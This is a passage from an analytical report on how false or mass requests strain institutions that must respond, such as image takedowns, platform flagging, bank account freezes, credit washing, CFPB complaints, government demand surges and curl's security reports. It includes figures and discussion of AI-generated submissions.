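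Copying the copyright counter-notice would be a poor fix because it would give the uploader, who may be an abusive former partner, the victim's contact details, and would put the image back online unless the victim went to court within about two weeks. A better process would keep the image offline while a moderator reviewed the uploader's objection, and would keep the requester's details private. An adult performer could then show a contract or prove that they are the person in the picture. This would protect most lawful images without exposing victims, though some would be wrongly removed for a few days.

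Platforms can offer such an appeal now, because the Act doesn't forbid it. They have little reason to, since restoring an image by mistake could cost them $53,088 and leaving it offline costs them almost nothing. Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* argues for strong enforcement but warns that abusive requests could also undermine trust in the Act as a remedy for victims. That gives supporters their own reason to want an appeal and the figures that Pfefferkorn asked for.

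### The European rule on repeat abusers

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Platforms must also stop processing notices, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. They must judge each case individually and consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the sender's total, how serious they were and, where possible, the sender's intent. Small firms are exempt.

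The DSA is unusual among laws that impose a duty to respond, because it temporarily lifts that duty toward people who repeatedly submit false notices. A US platform that ignored such a person's requests to remove intimate images would still be liable if one of the requests turned out to be valid.

The rule would suit a sender like Enforcity, which writes under its own name and carried on after repeated warnings. It would have done little about the T-shirt sellers, who had 65 accounts and a supply of invented names and could have switched to a new identity each time a platform suspended one. The words "frequently" and "manifestly" also set a high bar. A person who sends one careful lie about one article would never meet it, and neither would 50 people who each send one.

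People can also use DSA notices to try to silence criticism. Automattic reports that lawyers and private individuals have cited the DSA, and the EU's data protection law, to demand the removal of posts they consider defamatory. Deciding whether a post is defamatory often means separating opinion from fact, which a moderator can't do by looking at the post alone. WordPress.com has received few illegal-content reports under the DSA so far, with 71 in the second half of 2024 and 88 in the first half of 2025, according to Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2025). Defamation was the largest category in the later period, with 22 reports.

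The DSA requires platforms to publish how many senders they suspend for unfounded notices, and US law does not. A platform that reports no suspensions may have honest users or may never check for false notices. The DSA's rules on removal decisions may be more useful. Platforms must give reasons when they remove or hide something, and all but the small ones must run a system for complaints about those decisions. These rules give European uploaders a way to object that the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't provide.

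### Mass flagging

Most complaints on social media don't cite any law. A user flags a post or an account, and the platform's own policy determines what happens next. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this helps organised groups. Some platforms hide a heavily reported post until a moderator can look at it, and moderators may also remove a post because enough people have complained. A group that dislikes someone's views therefore has a reason to complain together.

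Counting complaints works well when people complain independently. If one viewer in 10,000 flags harmless posts by mistake, a harmless post seen by 10,000 people will get one flag on average, and about one such post in nine million will get ten or more. Ten independent flags are therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but ten friends, or one person with ten accounts, can produce ten flags in a minute. A fixed threshold also works poorly for popular posts, since a harmless one with 100,000 views would reach ten flags by mistake about half the time.

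The rate of bad-faith flagging is much harder to establish. In November 2014, Twitter let a nonprofit called Women, Action, and the Media collect harassment reports and pass on the serious ones. Matias, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter*, analysed the 811 reports from three weeks. They counted 317 as genuine harassment reports. The nonprofit escalated 161 cases to Twitter, which took action in 55% of them.

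Some of the 61% of reports that didn't qualify may have been incomplete, or about something offensive that wasn't harassment, so the figure doesn't measure false reports. Matias and colleagues did find people who flagged accounts to silence them, others who pretended to be victims to waste reviewers' time, and others who used the form to abuse the reviewers. The nonprofit had drawn heavy press coverage during an angry dispute about women in video games, so it probably attracted more hostile reports than an ordinary reporting button on a website would.

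Newer evidence shows that organised campaigns happen but is less clear about how common they are. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed large numbers of false complaints to get government critics taken off Facebook. Because the members also used duplicate accounts, the number of complaints overstated the number of people behind them. Companies find such networks by looking for coordination, so their findings reveal little about a single angry user who flags an opponent once, or about groups that coordinate better. Platforms could estimate how common abuse is by having moderators review a random sample of flags, but moderators can usually tell only whether a flag was wrong, not whether the sender knew it was.

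Generated content matters more when a complaint includes its own evidence, such as a screenshot of a threat, than when it flags a public post that moderators can read themselves. In 2014 Twitter required a link and refused screenshots. That policy blocked forged pictures, but it also failed people whose harassers posted a home address and deleted it before anyone could check. Accepting screenshots would help those people, but image tools now make screenshots easy to fake.

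This problem is harder to solve for private messages, because on an encrypted service the company can't look up what anyone wrote. When a user reports an account, WhatsApp forwards the last five messages of the conversation and Facebook Messenger forwards 30. Message franking lets the company verify that the accused person really sent a message, so a reporter can't invent one. It doesn't stop a reporter from provoking someone and then sending only the reply. Forwarding more of the conversation would expose that, but the people Wang and colleagues interviewed wanted to share only as much as moderators needed, and some thought reporting already gave up too much of their privacy.

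## Financial records: account freezes and identity-theft blocks

Banks can see that money arrived in an account but not why it was sent. Extortionists in South Korea exploit this by sending a small sum to a stranger, getting the stranger's account frozen because of the deposit, and demanding payment to lift the freeze.

### How a deposit freezes an account

The freeze comes from a law against voice phishing, in which callers trick people into handing over money. Under the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Special Act on the Prevention of Telecommunications-based Financial Fraud* (2011), as amended in 2023, a victim can apply to either the sending or the receiving bank for help. The receiving bank reviews the transaction and must immediately stop all payments from the account if it finds grounds for suspicion. The account holder also loses remote banking on all their other accounts,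 according to Asia Business Daily's *Unknown Money in Your Account?*.

The bank's check does little against a planted deposit because the deposit is real. Sometimes the extortionist sends a stranger money and then falsely reports having been tricked into it. In other cases, the extortionist arranges for money from an actual phishing victim to land in the stranger's account. The victim's report is then true, so the bank would freeze the account even if it could detect every false report.

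In one case, a man received 1 million won (roughly $700) from a stranger on a Friday night. Over the next three days, the sender made a series of one-won transfers with short messages attached, including a threat to go to the police on Monday. Spending the money might have counted as embezzlement, and contacting the sender could have exposed the man's personal details, so the safe course was to return the money through his bank's official procedure. Some senders never ask for money and instead file a report to have the recipient's account frozen as revenge.

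### Why the freeze lasts

The Act makes a bank pay for a user's loss if it wrongly fails to freeze an account, but the article that imposes the freeze has no matching rule for an account holder harmed by a mistaken freeze. Banks therefore favour freezing for the same reason that platforms favour removing a disputed image. If staff think a 1 million won deposit has a one in ten chance of being from phishing, releasing it costs the bank 100,000 won on average, while keeping it frozen takes little more than the time to answer an angry customer.

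The account holder can object, but must show with objective evidence that the account played no part in a fraud, or that the money was payment for goods or services or otherwise lawfully theirs. This is difficult for someone who doesn't know who sent the money. The bank then notifies the person who reported the fraud, and normally has to wait two months before lifting the freeze, unless the evidence is strong enough to justify lifting it sooner.

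An account holder who does nothing is worse off. They lose any claim to the disputed sum two months after the regulator publishes a notice about the account, and the money goes to the person who reported the fraud. An extortionist who used their own money could therefore get it back through the procedure they abused.

Korean banks may soon have more reason to freeze accounts. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces Measures to Strengthen Anti-vishing Capabilities in Financial Sector* (2025) announced government plans to make financial companies compensate phishing victims for some or all of their losses. This would help victims, but it would also make it more expensive for banks to release funds they have doubts about.

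### Korea's attempts to fix it

The Korean government and ruling party planned to introduce partial account freezes in February 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Relief for Victims of New 'Account Threat' Scam*. A bill that July proposed freezing only part of an account if its holder explained the deposit, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stopping Voice Phishing Using Bank Account Threats and Easy Remittance Abuse*.

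Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Damage from Easy Remittance Abuse to Be Blocked Faster* reports that the decree the cabinet approved in August 2024 also sped up freezes on money stolen through payment apps and required financial companies to run phishing detection systems. These apps let people send money with only a user name or phone number, which had made stolen money slow to trace.

The 2024 changes may have helped extortion victims, but they didn't end long freezes. In May 2026 the Financial Supervisory Service, the Korean regulator, was still describing account holders shut out for months. Banks at that point had no deadline for answering an objection, which the regulator then set. According to Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?*, banks must now decide within five business days, which they can extend by five and then by three more if they need further documents.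 If the deposit is small, the account has never been suspended before and its other transactions are clearly living expenses, the bank must promptly release everything except the disputed sum.

Both changes reduce what an extortionist can demand. A café owner who loses 200,000 won for each day without a working account would lose 12 million won in a 60-day freeze, and might think it sensible to pay a few million to end it. If the bank answers within a week, the owner loses at most 1.4 million won. If the bank holds only the stranger's deposit, the owner loses nothing and has no reason to pay. A shop may not qualify for the quick release, though, because its account shows business takings as well as living expenses.

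Nobody can tell yet how well this works, because the available figures count all frozen accounts and don't separate extortion from ordinary fraud.

| What the source counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts suspended | 27,652 in 2023 | 32,409 in 2024 | Asia Business Daily |
| Suspension requests at eight banks | 33,395 in 2021 | 49,012 in 2024 | Asia Business Daily |
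| Accounts frozen by the five largest banks | 32,683 in January–May 2025 | 72,128 in January–May 2026 | Lee |

The figures for requests come from Asia Business Daily's *Just Make a Quick Transfer* (2025). They exceed the number of suspended accounts for the same year, possibly because several people can report one account. The doubling in the last row, from Lee's *KB Kookmin Bank, Shinhan Bank and Peers See Fraud-Linked Account Freezes* (2026), is less alarming than it looks because the authorities had widened the rules to cover investment scams as well as voice phishing. Banking officials told Lee that traditional voice phishing had declined. A better measure, tracked monthly from May 2026, would be how many objections banks accept and how long they take.

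### Small transfers in India

Indian freezes usually start with a cybercrime complaint, after which police tell banks to block accounts that received some of the money involved. Even tiny transfers can trigger a freeze. In the Allahabad High Court case *Ashish Rawat* (2026), a bank had stopped transactions on an account over two transfers from September 2023, of 60 rupees and one rupee, which together come to less than a US dollar.

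The same judgment, which covered ten petitions, held that police need not warn an account holder before acting but may block only the tainted amount, not the whole account, according to Supreme Today's *Frozen Assets Unthawed* (2026). Asia Insurance Post's *Probe agencies can't freeze bank accounts involved in cyber fraud transactions* (2025) reports that the Bombay High Court had reached a similar conclusion the previous November.

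Practice has been slow to follow the Allahabad ruling. In Delhi High Court's *Tanmay Maini v. State, NCT of Delhi* (2026), decided nine days later, a bank had told a customer it was holding 21,674 rupees, but the customer couldn't use any of the account. *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports that in August the Allahabad court again told banks to limit holds to the disputed sum and to follow the Home Ministry's procedure for complaints about freezes. India's Supreme Court agreed in January to consider a petition for uniform rules, including a written, reasoned order for every freeze and notice to the account holder within 24 hours (LexisNexis' *SC agrees to take up plea for SOP* (2026)).

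These cases reached the courts as disputes about how police and banks behave, not as extortion, but some show how easily a private quarrel can lead to a freeze. In another Delhi High Court (2026) case, a man received 20,000 rupees for visa services and fell out with the customer, who complained to the national cybercrime portal. The man's accounts were then frozen. The court ruled that police can't freeze accounts indefinitely without any inquiry. The complaint might have been honest, but a dishonest one would have had the same effect.

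### Transfers that nobody can refuse

A cryptocurrency payment can get its recipient blocked even if nobody reports anything. Tornado Cash is a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, which barred Americans from dealing with it. Someone then used it to send small, unrequested sums to the public wallets of celebrities and other well-known people. Several cryptocurrency services that screened wallets for links to Tornado Cash blocked some of the recipients.

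The recipients couldn't have prevented this, because anyone can send ether to a wallet without the owner's consent. That September, the Treasury said its rules technically applied to such transfers but it wouldn't prioritise enforcement against late reports of them. This was sensible but of limited use, because the services, not the Treasury, had done the blocking.

South Korea's freeze duty has also applied to crypto exchanges since October 1, 2026, according to Cha & Kwon's *Crypto Voice Phishing Recovery in Korea* (2026). The Financial Services Commission explains that exchanges must freeze accounts they suspect of involvement in phishing. If exchange customers also can't refuse incoming transfers, extortionists may try the same trick there.

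### Erasing true debts

In the United States, the most common financial abuse of this kind is "credit washing," in which people falsely report their own debts as identity theft so that credit bureaus have to hide them within four business days. With the debts hidden, these people look like safer borrowers and can take out new loans.

The official report that the law requires is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because people can file one online at IdentityTheft.gov, an FTC site, without going to the police. ProSight, a banking industry body, says the volume of disputes was manageable until the FTC stopped requiring police reports. ProSight has an interest in fewer disputes, and going to the police would also take up genuine victims' time. But accepting sworn statements through a web form instead of at a police station clearly makes it easier to lie in bulk.

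Companies have sold credit repair services that included filing false identity theft reports. In March 2022 the FTC won an injunction against a Texas firm that allegedly charged $1,500 up front and then filed such reports, typically without its customers' knowledge, according to Goodwin's *FTC Stops Alleged Credit Repair Scheme that Filed False Identify Theft Complaints* (2022). The largest case came in August 2026, when a federal court temporarily halted Credit Glory, a network of 17 related companies (FTC). PYMNTS's *FTC Obtains Court Order Halting Credit Glory Operations* reports that the FTC alleges Credit Glory took nearly $200 million from consumers from 2016 onwards. Lassen News' *FTC stops sprawling credit repair scheme that scammed consumers* reports that some of this involved false reports filed on IdentityTheft.gov without customers' knowledge.

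A customer in that position has paid for help and is named as the source of a false official report. Others file such reports knowingly. In January 2026 the FTC warned that online influencers were telling people to report identity theft over debts they owed (FTC's *Influencers are pushing this illegal trick to “fix” your credit report* (2026)).

The best figures on scale come from TransUnion, one of the three big credit bureaus, which sells fraud detection and has a reason to make the problem look large. TransUnion's *The Dirt on Credit Washing* reports that the number of entries hidden after consumers claimed fraud or identity theft rose by 272% in a year. Entries hidden under a separate protection, for consumers who claimed to be victims of human trafficking, rose by 9,000%. The second increase probably started from a very small number, since a rise from ten to 910 would give the same percentage.

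TransUnion also found that lenders soon wrote off 31% of the accounts people opened after having an entry hidden, compared with 6% for people who had never had one hidden (TransUnion's *Credit Washing*). This is good evidence that many of the hidden debts were real. It doesn't show how many, because the 6% group includes everyone with a spotless record, and genuine victims of identity theft may also be short of money.

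### The flood at the complaint portal

Consumers can also complain to the CFPB, which passes each complaint to the company. The company normally has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 if it needs longer. People often attach a police report or an FTC identity theft report, and the bureaus generally handle such a complaint as a dispute or a request for a block.

CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives the totals.

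| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the complaints in 2025. The number of people involved is much smaller than the number of complaints, because one submission can produce complaints about four companies, and a consumer with a disputed debt has good reason to name all three bureaus and the lender.

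Nobody knows how many of these complaints are false. Companies returned about 469,800 of them in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud, but a single bureau accounted for more than 90% of those returns. If the three bureaus each received a third of the 5.1 million complaints about them, that bureau suspected fraud in about a quarter of its complaints, and the other two in at most 1.4% of theirs. Fraudsters are unlikely to have preferred one bureau so strongly, so the total mostly reflects differences in how the bureaus decide which complaints to label as suspected fraud.

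The bureaus' corrections are just as ambiguous as evidence that complaints were valid. In 2025 the bureaus reported changing or deleting something, or giving other non-monetary relief, in response to 2.1 million complaints, up from 1.3 million in 2024 (CFPB). The complaints may have been right, since credit reports often contain errors. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, cites an FTC study in which one in five consumers had a verified error in a credit report and one in 20 had a serious one (NCLC 2026). Or the bureaus may have found it cheaper to delete an entry than to investigate it, as platforms do with images. The companies also defined non-monetary relief differently, so even the increase is uncertain.

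The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), which covers the period to June 2025, found that all three credit bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to respond in the most recent months. It also found that a bureau had sent nearly the same reply more than 1,000 times. Someone whose credit report wrongly lists them as dead waits in the same queue as credit washers, who falsely claim identity theft to remove accurate debts from their reports.

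### The response in 2026

The bureaus' trade association, CDIA, had asked the CFPB for a warning notice, two-factor authentication and a limit on complaints per phone number, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. CDIA got much of what it asked for. Since February 4, 2026, people have had to confirm, before they complain, that they have already disputed the error with the bureau. The CFPB has also introduced two-factor authentication, which requires a working email address and mobile phone, and plans to check postal addresses. In June it said it was considering letting bureaus return complaints from people who hadn't disputed the entry first. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) calls the overhaul one of the most significant revisions since the CFPB started taking complaints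 in 2011.

Phone verification should make it harder for a company to file thousands of complaints under other people's names. The requirement to dispute first is harder to apply fairly, because the bureaus confirm earlier disputes at different rates. Around 90% of complainants report an earlier dispute. In the first half of 2025, Experian confirmed this about as often as consumers claimed it, whereas Equifax confirmed about 37% and TransUnion about 30%. If bureaus could reject complaints on this ground, a person's chance of having a complaint considered might depend on which bureau it was about.

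Consumer advocates object that the notices also make people agree to legally dubious statements, and that they burden honest complainants as well (NCLC, 2026). The CFPB has also proposed cutting its complaints team to 40% below its size at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB?* (2026). As with the Texas ban on anonymous reports, a fall in complaints wouldn't by itself show that the changes had worked.

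The changes also apply only to the portal. Anyone can still send an identity theft report straight to a bureau, which has the same four-day deadline.

### How much of this is AI

The CFPB blames large language models and AI agents for helping "bad actors" flood its system, but does not say how many complaints these tools wrote. *CFPB Cracks Down On Credit Washing As Complaints Soar* (2026), a post on the industry blog Frank on Fraud, reports that experts think bots and AI websites produce most credit disputes, but gives no measurement.

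The timing only partly fits AI as an explanation for the rise in complaints. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. AI tools spread in that second period, but so did credit advice on social media, and credit repair firms were already using the complaint portal. The CFPB lists all of these as causes and has not tried to separate their effects.

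Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that credit bureaus use software that rejects batches of complaints with phrases in common, and that the CFPB has acknowledged the bureaus need to work out how to handle complaints drafted with tools like ChatGPT. A credit repair firm could use a model to word every letter differently and get past the software. Honest people who ask the same chatbot for help might get similar letters and have them rejected as a batch.

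The Korean and Indian cases involve even less AI. The extortionists needed a bank transfer and a report, neither of which required a cloned voice or a forged document. All of these financial cases show the weakness in the duty to respond, but they do not yet establish the role of AI. AI could still increase freezes indirectly. If it helps phishers deceive more people, more stolen money will pass through accounts, and banks will freeze more of them, including some that belong to innocent people.

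### Who pays for a mistake

The four systems place the cost of error on different people.

| System | Who loses when the institution acts on a bad trigger | Who loses when it ignores a good one | How the person affected gets it reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean account freeze | Account holder | Phishing victim, then the bank, which must compensate them | Objection to the bank, with a decision in 5 to 13 business days |
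| Indian account freeze | Account holder | Fraud victim | Home Ministry procedure or a court petition |
| Sanctions screening of wallets | Wallet owner | The service, through possible penalties | Request to the service |
| US identity theft block | Lenders who can't see the debt | Identity theft victim, who keeps a stranger's debt on file | Bureau refuses or reverses the block |

False fraud reports support extortion in Korea but mainly a credit-repair business in the United States. A Korean café owner whose only account is frozen has no fraud department and may be unable to pay the rent, so an extortionist can demand money to withdraw the report. A US lender may lose money on a borrower who used a false identity-theft claim to clear a credit report, but it employs people to look for fraud and can spread the loss over thousands of customers, so it has no single urgent loss that someone could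 ransom.

One remedy would be to make banks compensate account holders for each day of an unfounded freeze, as Korean banks already must compensate users for failing to freeze. Banks would then have a reason to answer an objection on the first day instead of the fifth. But they would also have a reason to hesitate before freezing, and thieves can move stolen money out of an account within minutes. Starting the compensation only after the holder objects would avoid most of that problem, since the initial freeze would still cost the bank nothing.

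## Demand records: complaints, information requests and bug reports

The CFPB is one of many public bodies that blame AI for a surge in paperwork without having measured AI's share of it. Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for similar cases and kept 84 surges in demand. In most of them, people were asking in good faith for something they had a right to request, so the collection is better evidence about overload than about hoaxes.

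### Choosing the 84 cases

The search covered 13 kinds of government business in each country, including benefits, taxes, courts and information requests. A language model with web access proposed 2,288 services that AI might be straining. Models then gathered evidence on nearly all of these and criticised the results, and a researcher made the final decisions.

Each case had to pass three tests. AI had to make the request easier to make in some specific way, there had to be evidence of a matching change in demand, and a government body or reputable outside source had to have publicly blamed AI. About one candidate in 27 passed, and the third test ruled out the most.

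| Feature | Cases | Share of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials blame AI | 58 | 69% |
| Only outside sources blame AI | 26 | 31% |
| AI's main role is writing legal or official text | 73 | 87% |
| More requests | 50 | 60% |
| Longer or more complex requests | 76 | 90% |
| Both | 42 | 50% |
| Government responded | 47 | 56% |

Courts and legal services supplied the most cases, with 19, followed by complaints to regulators with ten.

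### More requests and longer requests

The overlap in the table shows that 34 services received longer or more complex requests without reporting a rise in the number of requests, while only eight reported a rise in number without longer or more complex requests. Limiting how many requests each person can send would not help those 34.

Suppose a complaints office accepts one complaint a month from each person, and 1,000 people send two pages each. At three minutes a page, staff need 100 hours to read them. If the same people use a chatbot to write ten pages each, staff need 500 hours, even though everyone is still within the limit. A flat fee wouldn't discourage longer complaints either, because a ten-page complaint costs no more to send than a two-page one. A page limit would restrict length, but a short letter that cites six court rulings, some of them invented, can still take an hour to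 check.

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits and social insurance, have received some letters of more than 4,000 pages, according to Schmitz and colleagues. At two minutes a page, reading one would take a judge more than three working weeks. The German judges' association NRV (2026) points out that courts must examine AI-written submissions as carefully as any others, so claimants may wait longer for a decision.

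Schmitz and colleagues also mention a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 that some of these courts largely attribute to AI. Official figures for whole states show much smaller increases. New cases rose by almost 20% in Hesse (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026) and by 8.2% in Saxony (Medienservice Sachsen, *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*). In North Rhine-Westphalia, ordinary claims rose by 9.3% to 66,308, still fewer than in any year from 2014 to 2021 (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026). The 55% figure probably describes the worst-affected courts or types of case.

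After shrinking for years, the backlog of claims in North Rhine-Westphalia grew by 4.3% in 2025. The courts received 5,637 more claims than in 2024 and finished 3,274 fewer, so the drop in finished claims accounts for more than a third of the reversal. Longer submissions or a shortage of staff could have slowed the judges down, but the figures don't show how much either contributed.

AI may matter most in urgent applications. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the social court's president wrote that much pointed to claimants' use of AI as the main cause of a jump in these applications, especially in the second half of the year. Yet the court's backlog rose by only 4.4%, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. Cases that arrived late in 2025 will mostly count in later averages, so the average could still rise.

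### Blaming bots in Australia

The requirement that a case be publicly attributed to AI did the most to shape this collection, and the Australian case shows that such an attribution can rest on little evidence. In September 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill to restrict freedom of information (FOI) requests, which people make to see official documents. The bill would have banned anonymous requests, charged between $30 and $58 for an application and let agencies stop work on any request after 40 hours, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The 40-hour limit is the most relevant to long requests because it caps the work on each request rather than the number of requests.

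Attorney-General Michelle Rowland and other members of the governing Labor Party defended the bill partly by blaming bots, foreign actors and criminal gangs, according to The Nightly's *Labor’s blame of ‘AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs’ for FOI attack*. Officials then admitted to a Senate hearing that they couldn't tell whether they had received any requests from AI bots (Johnson (2025), *No bots about it, government can't even identify if an FoI request*). The government could still be right about the bots, but a minister's statement is enough to pass the third test, whether or not the department has evidence for it.

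The bill passed the lower house in November 2025, but the Senate dropped it from its agenda in March 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025). No other party had supported it, and a minister said the government would revise and reintroduce it (The Daily Aus, *The Govt has ditched plans to restrict FOI requests*). Schmitz and colleagues say the return of FOI fees appears to be an effective response, but the fees in this bill never took effect, so they can't have reduced requests.

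### Cause and prevalence

Schmitz and colleagues say their method can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Demand also depends on things such as policy changes and the state of the economy. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly volume figures, and in some of those, volume was already rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

The best argument for AI's role is that officials and journalists in many countries have reported it across very different services, but their judgments may not be independent. Officials read the same news about AI, and blaming a backlog on chatbot letters is more comfortable than blaming it on a shortage of staff. If they are wrong, they could easily be wrong in the same direction. The claim that requests have become longer is better supported than the claim that they have become more numerous, since a clerk can see a 4,000-page letter but can't see why 500 extra people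 applied.

This also affects the 87% figure. Staff can often recognise generated prose, but a web form that an AI agent filled in looks like any other, so text generation may be the main mechanism or just the one that people notice.

The 84 out of 2,288 (3.7%) can't be read as the rate at which services have the problem, because the selection biased it in both directions. The model proposed candidates that seemed likely to have the problem, which raises the share. But even a badly affected service was left out if nobody had publicly blamed AI, which lowers it. The search may also have worked less well in some of the 12 countries because the prompts were all in English. One researcher made the final decisions, and no second person checked how consistently they applied the tests.

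### Deliberate campaigns over voter rolls

A few of the 84 cases involve organised campaigns, including mass FOI requests and mass challenges to US voter registrations. In a voter challenge, someone tells an election office that another person shouldn't be on the roll, and officials generally have to look into it. Schmitz and colleagues record an increase in both the number and complexity of these challenges.

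A voter challenge can serve both aims of a false report. An eligible person may lose their registration, and a large batch of challenges takes up staff time when the office is preparing for an election. But the people behind a deliberate campaign may be sincere. Suppose a group uses software to compare a county's 200,000 voters with a list of people who have moved away, and the software wrongly matches one voter in 200. The group would send 1,000 unfounded challenges and might believe every one. At 20 minutes each, handling them would take one official more than eight weeks of full-time work.

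The collection can't show how many of the real challenges came from software or how many were unfounded. But some senders in the 84 cases wouldn't be put off by a small fee or by having to recruit more people, since a campaign can do either more easily than a single applicant can.

### The hotline logs

In 2017, before generated text was convincing, people deliberately flooded VOICE, the US government hotline about crimes by immigrants, with mostly dishonest calls. Laufer and Grupen analysed 5,164 of its call logs and found two simple ways to separate spam from true reports.

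Among logs under 150 words, true reports far outnumbered spam, but the share of spam rose sharply in longer logs. Laufer and Grupen think the spammers were trying to waste operators' time.

Spam and true reports also differed in topic. Software converted each log into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped logs whose numbers were close together. When the researchers ran spam and true reports separately, the spam fell into 34 groups and the true reports into 13. Besides the UFO calls, the spam groups included complaints about government spending, abuse of the operators, and calls in which the caller stayed silent or played music. Laufer and Grupen didn't measure how accurately a person skimming the groups could label them.

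Neither method looks safe against generated text. Many VOICE callers strayed from the subject because they wanted to mock the hotline or protest against it. Someone who wanted to deceive it could have a model write only about the 13 genuine topics, and sorting by topic would then do little to separate false reports from true ones. Software might still group reports generated from the same basic prompt, but this would carry the same risk to honest chatbot users as the credit bureaus' batch rejections.

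Length fails for a different reason. Honest people now send long reports too, according to evidence from a software project.

### curl's security reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Anyone can report a security flaw in it to a small team of maintainers. No law obliges them to respond, as Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, explains in *ignore the slop* (2026). But some of them sell support contracts that promise secure releases, and their reputation depends on fixing flaws. They can't simply refuse to list minor flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities either, because reporters can appeal and someone else will then list them (Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). In practice the team has to assess every report.

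It is also one of the few bodies to publish how many reports it gets and how many are right.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Roughly 2 a week in 2024 | Above 15% |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate, then more than 1 a day | 15–16% |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not published |
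| One batch from Anthropic, November 2026 | 45 | 11% |
| One week in late November 2026 | 8 | None |

The 2024 rate is inferred from Stenberg's *The pressure*, which puts the spring 2026 rate at four to five times that of 2024. The 2025 rate comes from Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). *From suspicion to published curl CVE* also describes a team of seven experienced maintainers who usually send a first reply within an hour and take anywhere from hours to several days to assess a claim.

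From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid reporters over $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In 2025 it filled up with reports that Stenberg called AI slop. One example in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) described a flaw in a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened, and included made-up debugging output. The team ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for inventing flaws. It decided against charging reporters a fee, partly because that would turn away some people with real findings.

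Reports fell in February but rose to more than before in March, and this time most were good. Stenberg says made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring.

Ending the payments probably doesn't explain the rise in quality, though it may have driven off some of the people sending junk. In an informal poll Stenberg ran for *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. Better AI tools are a simpler explanation. The bounty can't fully explain the junk either, since reports to comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or declined slightly.

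Valid reports turned out to be more work than invalid ones, because for each real vulnerability someone has to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. When the team received 3.5 reports a week and confirmed at most 5% of them, it had at most about one real vulnerability to handle every six weeks. At seven reports a week with 15% confirmed, it had about one every week. In May the project expected to publish 55 vulnerabilities in 2026. By mid-September it had published 45 and had 20 more waiting, according to Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*.

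The curl team stopped accepting security reports from July 1 to August 3, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), but this did not end the overload. Since October 26 the team has asked people to post less serious findings in public, where volunteers can help assess and fix them. More than 200 people have contributed code to curl in 2026, a record, and many use AI themselves. AI tools have therefore added some capacity to handle the reports they helped produce, although Stenberg now spends more time reviewing the volunteers' work.

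The batch of 45 in November, an example of modern AI reports, came from a free scanning service that curl had asked to join and that Anthropic runs for important open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that five findings were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but the scanner had labelled them all security vulnerabilities. Another 25 findings arrived in the first week of December, and the team put them off until after its next release.

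Stenberg complains that nearly all AI reports, including accurate ones, are far too long. Reports now run to hundreds of lines even when the problem is simple. A long report in the VOICE logs was probably spam, but at curl length is mostly a sign that someone used AI, and by October everyone was using it.

curl also has an advantage that most institutions in this position lack. Its team can run the code and see whether the flaw is there, and AI reports often come with a working demonstration. A moderator with an image-removal request or a detective with an anonymous tip has nothing comparable to run. If convincing but false reports reached them in the same numbers, they would have the extra work without an equally reliable way to throw the false ones out.

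### Moderate strain or an arms race

Schmitz and colleagues think the strain on governments is moderate so far. They found overworked staff, requests for more money and calls to loosen legal duties to respond, but no collapse. They expect friction to stop most surges, as it has after earlier changes in technology, though friction tends to shut out poorer and less confident applicants.

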